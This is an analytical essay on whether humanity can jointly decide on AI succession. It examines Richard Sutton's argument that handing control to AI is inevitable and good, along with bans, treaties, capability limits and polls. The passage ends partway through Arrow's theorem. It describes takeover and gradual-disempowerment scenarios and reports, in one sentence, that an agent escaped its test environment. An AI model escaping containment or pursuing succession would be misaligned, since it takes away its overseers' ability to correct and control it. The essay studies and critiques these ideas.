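# Is there a unified humanity whose will should decide AI succession?

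## Sutton's argument that humanity has no common will and succession is inevitable

AI succession is the passing of control over the future from present-day humans to AI systems or AI-enhanced humans, whether or not humans survive the change. It is usually discussed alongside superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work. People who want humans to stay in charge tend to hope to achieve this through alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals and behavior match what its makers or users intend or value. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2024) told fellow researchers, "Most of us think that human control is essential."

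According to *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*, a profile by his research institute, Amii, University of Alberta professor Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward, and wrote a leading textbook on it with Andrew Barto. He won the 2024 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computing. Sutton expects control to pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people whatever anyone prefers, partly because he thinks humanity has no way of acting as one. His opponents answer that people can and should decide together whether this happens.

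Predicting AI succession is different from approving of it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large lab and who expected the permanent disempowerment of humanity, thought nobody could stop superintelligence any more, and added that this was "not my preferred outcome". Successionists, by contrast, approve of succession. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel's definition, in which successionists see AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to hold the machines down, or even to align them. Sutton both predicts succession and approves of it, and his reasons for one do not always support the other.

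### From the 2023 talks to the four steps

In July 2023 Sutton gave a talk titled *AI Succession* at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where he said, "I don't think we should fear succession." *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes this line to condemn it and calls him an "egregious example" of a collaborator with AI.

He gave his reasons at a University of Toronto conference the same year. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define them. He said that some AIs, though not self-driving cars, might be more like citizens than tools. People with different goals manage to live together, he argued, so people and AIs might too, without perfect alignment. He added that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would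 be unethical, and that they might end up as our "successors" anyway. His question about who would define human goals already implied the point he later put first, that if humans share no set of goals, an instruction to align AI with human goals has no single target.

The argument took its clearest form in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (RL is reinforcement learning, and LLMs are large language models such as those behind ChatGPT). Sutton gave four steps:

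1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified, dominant point of view, and there is "no consensus about how the world should be run".
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded from these four steps that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", though it could turn out well or badly. Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion, so the interview doesn't really test the argument. The conclusion also covers very different futures, including a world run by people with better memories and one run by machines with no human ancestry. Defining succession this broadly makes it easier to call inevitable, but also makes the claim less informative.

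Sutton approves of succession for a separate reason, his view of the history of the universe. In his account, humans, animals and plants are replicators. People can make new intelligent beings by having children, without understanding how intelligence works. AIs, however, are designed, and whoever understands a mind can change it in new ways and at new speeds. Designed minds can also design others. He counts this shift from replication to design as one of four great stages of the universe, after dust, stars, and planets with life, and thinks people should be proud of bringing it about. It seems to him that people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring or as strangers.

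Sutton's stages of the universe do little to support his forecast that succession is inevitable. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique of such predictions, faults the Microsoft executive Mustafa Suleyman for avoiding the idea that the cosmos has a built-in purpose only by treating technology itself as having an inevitable fate. Sutton's four steps are better because they begin with a political fact, but his stages are open to the same criticism. In describing the stages, Sutton also assumes that people will understand the minds they make, whereas Patel worried partly about giving power quickly to "entities we don't fully understand".

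### Nobody can stop it, and nobody should

Sutton concludes from the lack of a common view that nobody is in a position to stop succession and that nobody is entitled to fix the future for everyone else. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, because other people want different futures, and this leads to conflict. He thinks it is better to work on one's own goals and family, which a person can influence.

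He had made the moral case in more political terms that June at the National University of Singapore. According to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control" and that central authorities may abuse their power or get in the way of people's lives. The alternative, he said, is decentralized cooperation, with authority spread across many levels. He called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world". In Shanghai three months later, he said that certain organizations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

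The two conclusions are in tension, because if nobody can arrange a stop, there is little reason to urge an audience to "resist the calls for centralised control". Sutton could reply that a failed attempt at control might still do great harm. That is fair, but his urgency suggests he thinks control could at least partly succeed. He also works to make control harder. The Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded in 2023, gives its results away, and he told the Singapore audience that "no country can dominate and control this research output". The inability to stop is therefore partly the result of choices people make, including Sutton's.

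Decentralized cooperation also poses a difficulty for the conclusion that succession is inevitable. It lets many parties act together without a single government or a shared philosophy. If it can produce everything good in the world, it is hard to see why it could never produce an agreement to hold off on building something.

Sutton also told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states, and that even as a citizen he often feels that states are "out of control". This is another reason he thinks little would be lost. The Trajectory's interview with him, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* (2024), makes the same point in its title. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes the opposite view, that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" in setting its goals. Both can be right, because they use "humanity" in different senses.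 Humans, rather than some other species, have set human goals, but humanity as a body has rarely set any. But most people's lack of control over the bombs doesn't mean that no human controls them, and a citizen with little say over a government can still lose a good deal if the government stops being human. Sutton's observation could equally be a reason to give people more say.

### Whether the conclusion follows

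The second, third and fourth steps are forecasts, and each depends on the unstated condition that nobody intervenes. For example, researchers will reach superintelligence if nobody stops them, and the most intelligent things will gather power if nobody keeps it from them. Only the first step could establish that condition, but it does not do so as Sutton states it.

Sutton's argument requires that people be unable to agree on and enforce one prohibition, but he asserts only that they disagree about how to run the world. Suppose three people are choosing among four futures. One ranks them A, B, C, X; another B, C, A, X; and the third C, A, B, X. They have no agreed favourite and no prospect of one, but they all rank X last and could immediately agree to rule it out. Polling would have to show whether real people also rank succession last, but the logical point stands either way. Rival governments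 that agreed on almost nothing else have signed arms treaties.

Sutton could make a stronger version of the argument, one he hints at with the words "eventually" and "over time" in his steps. A ban fails if anyone succeeds in breaking it even once. If it had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of lasting fifty years and about a 13% chance of lasting a century. With any constant annual risk, however small, the chance that the ban survives approaches zero over time. This seems to be the best case for inevitability, and it doesn't depend on humanity lacking a shared outlook.

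This arithmetic proves less than it appears to. The yearly risk need not stay constant, because better monitoring could lower it and cheaper computing could raise it. The same arithmetic would make nuclear war inevitable, yet few people conclude that they should stop trying to prevent one. Even a ban that failed after sixty years would have let people choose to delay succession for that long, and they might use the time to settle its terms.

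The dates Sutton cites leave some time for a joint decision. In July 2026 he told reporters in Shanghai that the industry's median estimate for general intelligence was 2040, and that it could come ten years earlier or twenty years later (Jin, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). But Teslo found people in San Francisco who expected AI to begin improving itself within months. On that schedule, a joint decision would be much harder in practice, although the logic is the same.

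The fourth step, that the most intelligent inevitably come out on top, is also open to question. According to Rifat, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas said at the Toronto conference that the historical record holds "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed, adding that he wanted approaches that avoid dominance. This doesn't refute the step, since humans could lose power without being exterminated, but it is in tension with it. So is the remark about atom bombs, because control of them depends on offices, laws and armies rather than intelligence. A defender would say that the gap between a superintelligence and a person will be far wider than any gap between people, and that humans did come to dominate other animals. That is plausible and makes the step a reasonable bet, but "sure to happen" is too strong. Rifat also reports that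 participants in that session agreed that technological history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can matter.

### Patel's objections, and voluntary change

Patel granted that succession would come, and pressed Sutton on how people should feel about it and what they should do. He said that calling AIs part of humanity doesn't answer those questions, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would calmly hand power to a generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have little influence, and that a person's view of change depends on how good the present looks, which to him is "pretty bad".

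Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change. A Russian in the 1900s who was tired of the tsar, he said, would still have wanted to know what kind of change was coming before supporting it. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned against entitlement, the feeling that "we are here first", and asked how much control one species on one planet ought to have. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because Patel had asked only for some knowledge of the direction and some influence over it, and Sutton had already accepted that some successions would be worse than others.

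Patel then compared the situation to raising children. Parents shouldn't plan for a son to become president, he said, but they can raise him to behave decently if he does. Sutton asked whether there are universal values. Patel thought not, but said people can still teach a child to be honest or to refuse a harmful request. Sutton accepted this ("That's all good") but predicted that the children will still come up with values that seem strange to their grandparents. A similar reply applies to the first step of Sutton's argument, since people who disagree about what is ultimately good can agree on a few things that matter. In Singapore, Sutton said he would prefer to leave the AI alone and change its surroundings so that cooperation is the natural thing for it to do.

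In response to the comparison with children, Sutton said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and he called this a very important point. That position is hard to reconcile with his argument.

It is unclear what would make succession voluntary. If everyone affected must consent, a single refusal blocks it. If a majority must consent, somebody has to ask people and count the answers, which is a way for humanity to decide as one. Perhaps Sutton means something looser, that each person freely chooses whether to use AI, merge with it or leave it alone, and succession is the combined result. That fits his preference for decentralization best. But by his own fourth step, those who decline will live in a world where more intelligent things hold the resources and power, and they will not have chosen that. He has a fair reply, that a ban also imposes something on the people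 who want to build AI. But if both courses impose something on somebody, the demand for voluntary change cannot by itself favour succession. Taken seriously, that demand seems to require consulting the people whom succession would affect.

### Whether he has changed his mind

Sutton has kept this position in his public statements in 2026, though he has spent more of the year on engineering. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a February talk at UCLA, Sutton (2026) wrote that people should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" in the politics of both AI and people, and should embrace AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". Judging from The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), his MIT lecture that month was about the design of a learning agent. So was his talk in July on his return to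 the Shanghai conference, which Hu (2026) covered in *AI要像婴儿般自主进化*.

That month he also left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start his own lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In an interview about the new company, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an investor asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton said, adding that the world would become more exciting for them. This is milder than talk of succession but consistent with it, because people can lead interesting lives in a world they no longer control. He described a robotics project to Jin in a similar spirit, as raising robots to maturity so that they can join human society and serve it. He did not withdraw any of the four steps in these remarks.

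Russell also knows of people who would hand the planet to intelligent machines, and in a 2024 talk he replied to them, "I disagree, we could take a vote on that." He said it in passing, but a vote would assume that humanity has a common will, meaning a judgment that one can fairly ascribe to humanity as a whole and not only to its members one by one. It would also assume that humanity could carry out that will against those who would rather build the machines, and that the decision would have authority over the people who voted the other way, later generations, and perhaps the AIs themselves.

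## The case that people should decide together, and whether they could

People who want a joint decision on AI succession usually begin with who decides now. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI called for the world's people to set the limits on AI democratically, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Three years later, a few companies still choose what to train and when to release it. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses them of acting without the people's consent. The journalist Garrison Lovely objects that "No one voted for" the project of replacing people with machines. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) also quotes a denial from Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei calls it absurd to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will to AI, and says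 that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern the technology. So the companies accept democratic control in principle, at least in public, and the dispute is over what it requires of them.

A joint decision seems to matter more here than for most technologies because nobody can opt out. Someone who dislikes social media can mostly leave it alone, but a person who never touches AI would still live in a world that AI ran. The change may also be permanent. If humanity regrets waiting, it can still build superintelligence later, but if it loses control, it may have no way to get it back.

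But waiting also does permanent harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay means the deaths of people who could have been saved. This is a serious objection to waiting indefinitely, but it doesn't show that the companies should be the ones to weigh those lives against the risk. Some of the cures may also come from AI well short of superintelligence.

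The MIT physicist Max Tegmark has been urging people to choose their future with AI for nearly a decade. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0* he describes a dozen possible futures with advanced AI, including one in which machines gently replace humans, who come to see them as worthy descendants, and he asks readers which they want. He argues that people who ask only what will happen treat themselves as bystanders to something they are causing. More recently he has compared AI to medicine, where a company must satisfy a regulator that a drug is safe before selling it. The comparison is useful against Sutton because it changes the default. Nobody could build superintelligence until somebody had made the case for it, so humanity would not have to agree on how the world should be run.

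### The Statement on Superintelligence

Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should end only once scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead.

The call to ban AI superintelligence has signatories from groups that rarely agree. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The conservative group TPUSA also names the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Virgin founder Richard Branson, and gives an early total of more than 29,000. The Future of Life Institute's count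 later passed 71,000. These signatures are evidence that people with very different politics can agree on which outcome is worst, and a prohibition needs that kind of agreement. They are weak evidence about humanity as a whole, because the signatories are self-selected.

The Statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, or whether the public support must come from a majority of Americans, say, or of the world. The first condition also includes the word "controllably." An AI that had taken over the final say from people would presumably not be under their control, so this condition seems to rule out succession by superintelligence even if the public came to want it.

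### How the Turing laureates divide

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, six years before Sutton won it with Barto. Hinton's forecast is close to Sutton's. He has guessed that AI will end up taking over, but he says he hopes he is wrong, and he signed a call to prevent it.

Bengio thinks the outcome is still open. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. If it worked, it might help meet the Statement's first condition. LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start a company, dismisses talk of AI wiping out humanity. He thinks human-level intelligence will come from designs other than language models, and that engineers can give those machines objectives that keep them subordinate to people.

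These four disagree mainly about whether humans will stay in charge of the machines. LeCun expects that they will, so he sees no need for a ban, while Hinton and Bengio support one because they doubt it. Of the four, only Sutton both expects succession and recommends it.

### What a treaty would contain

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The draft is one of the most detailed plans for a prohibition. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI.

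The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is roughly a twentieth of what outside estimates give for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which is about 2 × 10²⁵. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would be allowed under monitoring. Owners of any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia training chip, would have to keep it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s at typical efficiency perform about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would need around five years to reach the limit, so someone hiding a cluster that small couldn't do much with it.

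A fixed ceiling would weaken as methods improved. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what took 8 × 10²⁵ at the start, which is about four times GPT-4's total. So the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. A technical body set up by the coalition would track chips and inspect data centres, while governments would rely on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers.

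Under MIRI's plan, states that refused to join would lose access to advanced chips and might face sanctions. If a state still seemed close to building superintelligence, members could turn to sabotage and, as a last resort, a military attack on its facilities. Leaving enforcement to members in this way is alarming, because a coalition that bombs a data centre in a nuclear-armed country may start the catastrophe it meant to prevent. Policing research would also require the centralized control that Sutton warns against, and his worry about abuse seems reasonable.

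MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and that advances in AI could make the agreement's limits less effective. The second problem has become more important since then. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. As methods improve faster, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls faster too.

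ControlAI, a London campaign group, is trying to build political will. By the end of 2025, more than a hundred British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

### What people inside the companies propose

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, accepts neither Sutton's forecast nor MIRI's remedy. He argued against banning superintelligence in a public debate with Tegmark in 2025, but at Harvard in October 2026 he attacked what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably displace humans as the force directing society. He told the audience, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). On 18 November he published a version of the lecture, *The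 Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), as his own view and not the company's. He said people in the industry agree on a future directed by machines because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

Ball's evidence is that believers in the consensus have overestimated the pace. He said that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted much more joblessness than there is. This counts against their timing, but what they predict could still happen later. Ball also conceded that he might be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones, many principles of liberalism "may well have to go out the window". This is a large concession, because competition is the main reason people give for thinking the process is inevitable. Ball urged his listeners to use AI to expand their own abilities, which individuals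 can choose to do but no institution can enforce.

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a rule in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that there should be evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future.

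They suggest using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The model gives some probability p to each word (strictly, each word fragment) that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and published the company's own figures even though they help competitors.

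Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It describes a model only after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, and misses the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. A cap on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

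Labs could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would score badly on ordinary text and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a limit would be better than nothing, and useful as part of a larger scheme.

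Choosing a measure is probably easier than setting and enforcing a limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence but, as in 2023, doesn't say how society would decide. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, was harsher, calling the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That goes too far. OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, so a company can stop, at least briefly and at a cost. But under Pachocki's scheme, as Kaplan describes it,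 each lab would adopt the common limits individually and police itself, so it could later abandon them.

Anthropic looks to Congress for enforcement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside each company, as well as speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A statute could also set penalties. However, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. An American statute also wouldn't bind a laboratory in China.

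### Rivalry, antitrust and the claim that the future is fixed

The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that wants to automate all work, argued in a 2025 essay, *The future of AI is already written*, that people cannot collectively choose whether a technology arrives. They compare civilization to a stream running downhill rather than a ship with a captain. Inventors have often made the same discovery independently at nearly the same time, and societies in the Americas and Eurasia each developed farming, cities and writing without contact. The founders conclude from this that technologies arrive once their prerequisites exist, that full automation will too, and that people can influence only the details and timing.

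The founders have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the history is real. It shows that one inventor's refusal achieves little, because somebody else will invent the same thing. It is much weaker evidence about a rule that binds every inventor at once. The ancient societies that took up farming weren't trying to prohibit it, and they had no inspectors to enforce a ban. The essay's concession on timing also matters a good deal to people alive today.

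Rivalry between the United States and China is a more specific obstacle. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Tegmark replies that a race to build something nobody can control is a suicide race, which has no winner. They disagree largely because of how likely they think it is that a country would lose control of the superintelligence it builds. Suppose that probability is p, and that a country gains 1 if it builds superintelligence and keeps control, but suffers a loss of 10 if it doesn't. If its rival is holding back, building is worth (1 − p) − 10p, which is negative once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Above that threshold, each government does better to hold back as long as it can see the other doing the same, while below it each is tempted to build regardless of what the other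 does.

This calculation doesn't depend on shared values. Two hostile governments could both hold back out of self-interest if they feared losing control and could verify each other's restraint. But if either expects the other to cheat, building may look like the smaller risk even when p is high. This makes verification more important than a common philosophy, and Amodei says verifying compliance across borders would be hard. He notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step in that direction.

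American antitrust law makes it legally risky for companies to coordinate without governments. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, so a pact to delay better models could look like a cartel even if its members wanted only safety. Amodei describes some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" without government support. This may be one reason Pachocki's limits are for labs to adopt individually. Antitrust law is an obstacle to private pacts, but it doesn't rule out a joint decision, since Congress could require the same restraint by law.

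Ben Rhodes, who advised President Obama on foreign policy, thinks these excuses support one another. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) observes that the companies say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say they can't stop because of China. Each party uses another's inaction to explain its own, which is a real coordination problem but doesn't prove that nobody could act.

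### Human cloning as a test

Human reproductive cloning is perhaps the closest thing to a technology that the world has declined to use, although the UN failed to agree on a binding ban. France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against it in 2001, and almost every government agreed that nobody should clone a baby. But the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, and in 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, which asked states to prohibit all human cloning incompatible with human dignity.

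Even so, more than twenty years after the declaration, there is no verified case of a cloned human being. The declaration can't explain much of this restraint, since many national bans came before it. Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001 and then voted against the declaration because it wanted to protect research on embryos. China also voted against it, though it opposed reproductive cloning. Governments already agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned, even though they couldn't agree on a text. This counts against the first of Sutton's four steps, that there is no common view.

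The reasons for the restraint are less encouraging, because nearly all of them are reversed for AI. Scientists needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep, and a similar failure rate in humans would mean miscarriages and badly damaged children. Few people want a clone, and those who want a child have other ways to get one. No army or company falls behind by not cloning people. But customers want AI, governments see military value in it and, as Rhodes notes, investors have bet trillions of dollars on it.

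A breach would also matter more. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, against a widely shared norm, and a court sent him to prison. The norm survived because two edited children don't force anyone else to edit theirs. A single uncontrolled superintelligence might end the restraint for everybody. AI development is easier to detect than cloning, since a giant data centre is harder to hide than a fertility clinic, but better methods may shrink that advantage. The cloning case shows that restraint is possible without a world government or a binding treaty, but it gives little reason to expect the same for AI, where the incentives are so strong.

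### Losing control without a decision

Everything so far assumes that there will be a decision to make. Jan Kulveit and colleagues questioned this in a 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose influence through many small steps of automation, with no single moment of decision, even if nobody wants succession and no AI rebels. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If a firm replaces its staff with cheaper AI, its rivals must follow or lose business. As wages shrink, governments draw more of their revenue from AI companies and less from citizens, so they have less reason to listen to citizens. Those companies can then lobby for rules that speed up automation.

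Altman makes a similar distinction, saying that control could pass to AI by accident or by design (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). The columnist Ezra Klein worries that people will give their lives over to systems they don't understand, one reasonable decision at a time. In *Would I Press the AI Button?*, Fondacaro (2026) replies that Klein is looking from the top of the intellectual hierarchy. Most people already live among others who understand things better than they do, he argues, and what matters is the institutions and markets AI enters. That is a fair point about pride, but Kulveit and colleagues are worried about those same institutions. A patient who doesn't understand medicine still has a vote, a wage and a lawyer, but could lose these protections.

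A slow process would give voters time to notice the trend and reverse it, which a sudden takeover would not. But their means of reversing it, such as strikes and tax revenue, weaken as the process continues, so a decision that is easy early on may be impossible later.

A ban on superintelligence would not prevent a gradual loss of human power, because AI trained within any legal limit could still replace most workers and officials. A collective decision on succession would therefore have to cover how people use AI as well as how capable it may become. It would have to say which powers must stay with humans, such as commanding weapons, judging crimes and making laws, and whether an AI may own property or run a company with no human in charge. Somebody would need to watch for gradual losses, perhaps by tracking the share of national income paid for human work, and have the authority to respond.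 The decision would also need a rule for AI-enhanced humans, whom Sutton counts among the possible successors. That rule may be the hardest to write, because a person could improve their memory a little every year without ever crossing an obvious line.

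## Whether people agree, and whether their views can be combined

Pollsters often ask Americans about AI but rarely about succession itself. In November 2026, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, asked about a closely related subject, the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo 2026) reports that, of just over 2,000 people selected to represent American adults, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 58% said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing.

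Because these were hopeful futures, without extinction or rebellion, Teslo takes the answers as a rejection of "AI gone right". That seems plausible, though people may find it hard to picture a world run by machines without picturing it going wrong. With 2,000 respondents, the sampling error is about two points either way, so 59% is a clear majority, though far from unanimous.

Blue Rose and pollsters with other sponsors all find that most Americans are uneasy about AI. A reader might still be suspicious of Blue Rose because of its politics. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) dismissed an earlier Blue Rose report on AI as a Democratic messaging document, because the report's last slide gave its aim as finding rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". ITIF has its own interest here, since it is a think tank that takes money from technology companies.

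The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). That figure is higher than Blue Rose's 68% partly because respondents could rate every goal as very important without having to choose between them. About half also rated promoting innovation as extremely or very important.

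### Slowing and stopping

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This looks inconsistent with the 58% who would press Blue Rose's button.

The most likely explanation is the choice of answers people were given. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey, also from September, that offered four options on the pace of AI. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. If opinion was the same in November and everyone in the 30% would also press the button, the other 28 points probably came mostly from people who would rather slow down but preferred stopping to carrying on when they had no middle option. The two halts also differ, since Quinnipiac's would last only until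 the systems' safety could be evaluated.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, measured a similar effect among 1,007 likely voters in June. In its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when voters could choose safety standards instead. Only 6% wanted to allow data centres with no AI rules. Many people who support a ban therefore seem to want some kind of action, not necessarily a ban.

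Surveys about superintelligence find a similar majority. The consulting firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. A year earlier, the firm surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) reports that a majority backed slow, regulated development and a majority also backed an immediate pause. Some respondents must therefore have supported both, and campaigners for either policy could accurately cite the survey.

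Polls differ even on which age groups are more worried. AIPI found that concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over, whereas in the AP-NORC poll people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Americans also don't rank AI high among their political concerns. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues. Voters from both parties agreed that the public should decide AI's future rather than Silicon Valley billionaires. But the poll's client was a new group led by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, and few people would side with the billionaires in a question worded that way.

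### Evidence from outside the United States

Americans make up about 4% of humanity and are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, tied with Italians for the highest share. In South Korea, 16% said the same. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. This difference matters because a ban on superintelligence would need China's support.

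These surveys were about everyday AI, though, and people can like a translation app without wanting AI to govern. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in the UK worry about AI's economic effects, but that is weak evidence of whether they would accept a well-run world under AI control.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology, began its Global Dialogues in 2024. In them, about a thousand people from some seventy countries answer questions about AI online and vote on one another's written answers. Participants have tended to say that they trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. This makes it less clear that humanity wants humans in charge, although trusting a chatbot's advice is very different from wanting it to govern.

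A thousand people from seventy countries is about fourteen per country, too few to represent any of them, and the method leaves out the quarter or so of humanity that is offline. The Dialogues can show that a hope or fear turns up in very different cultures, but not that most of humanity holds it. There seems to be no representative worldwide survey on AI succession, so the claim that humanity rejects it is for now extrapolated from Americans' views.

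### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a perfect survey did exist, and everyone on Earth had ranked the possible futures. Somebody would still need an aggregation rule, a procedure such as majority voting that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

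- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to hold.
- The group's ranking is consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
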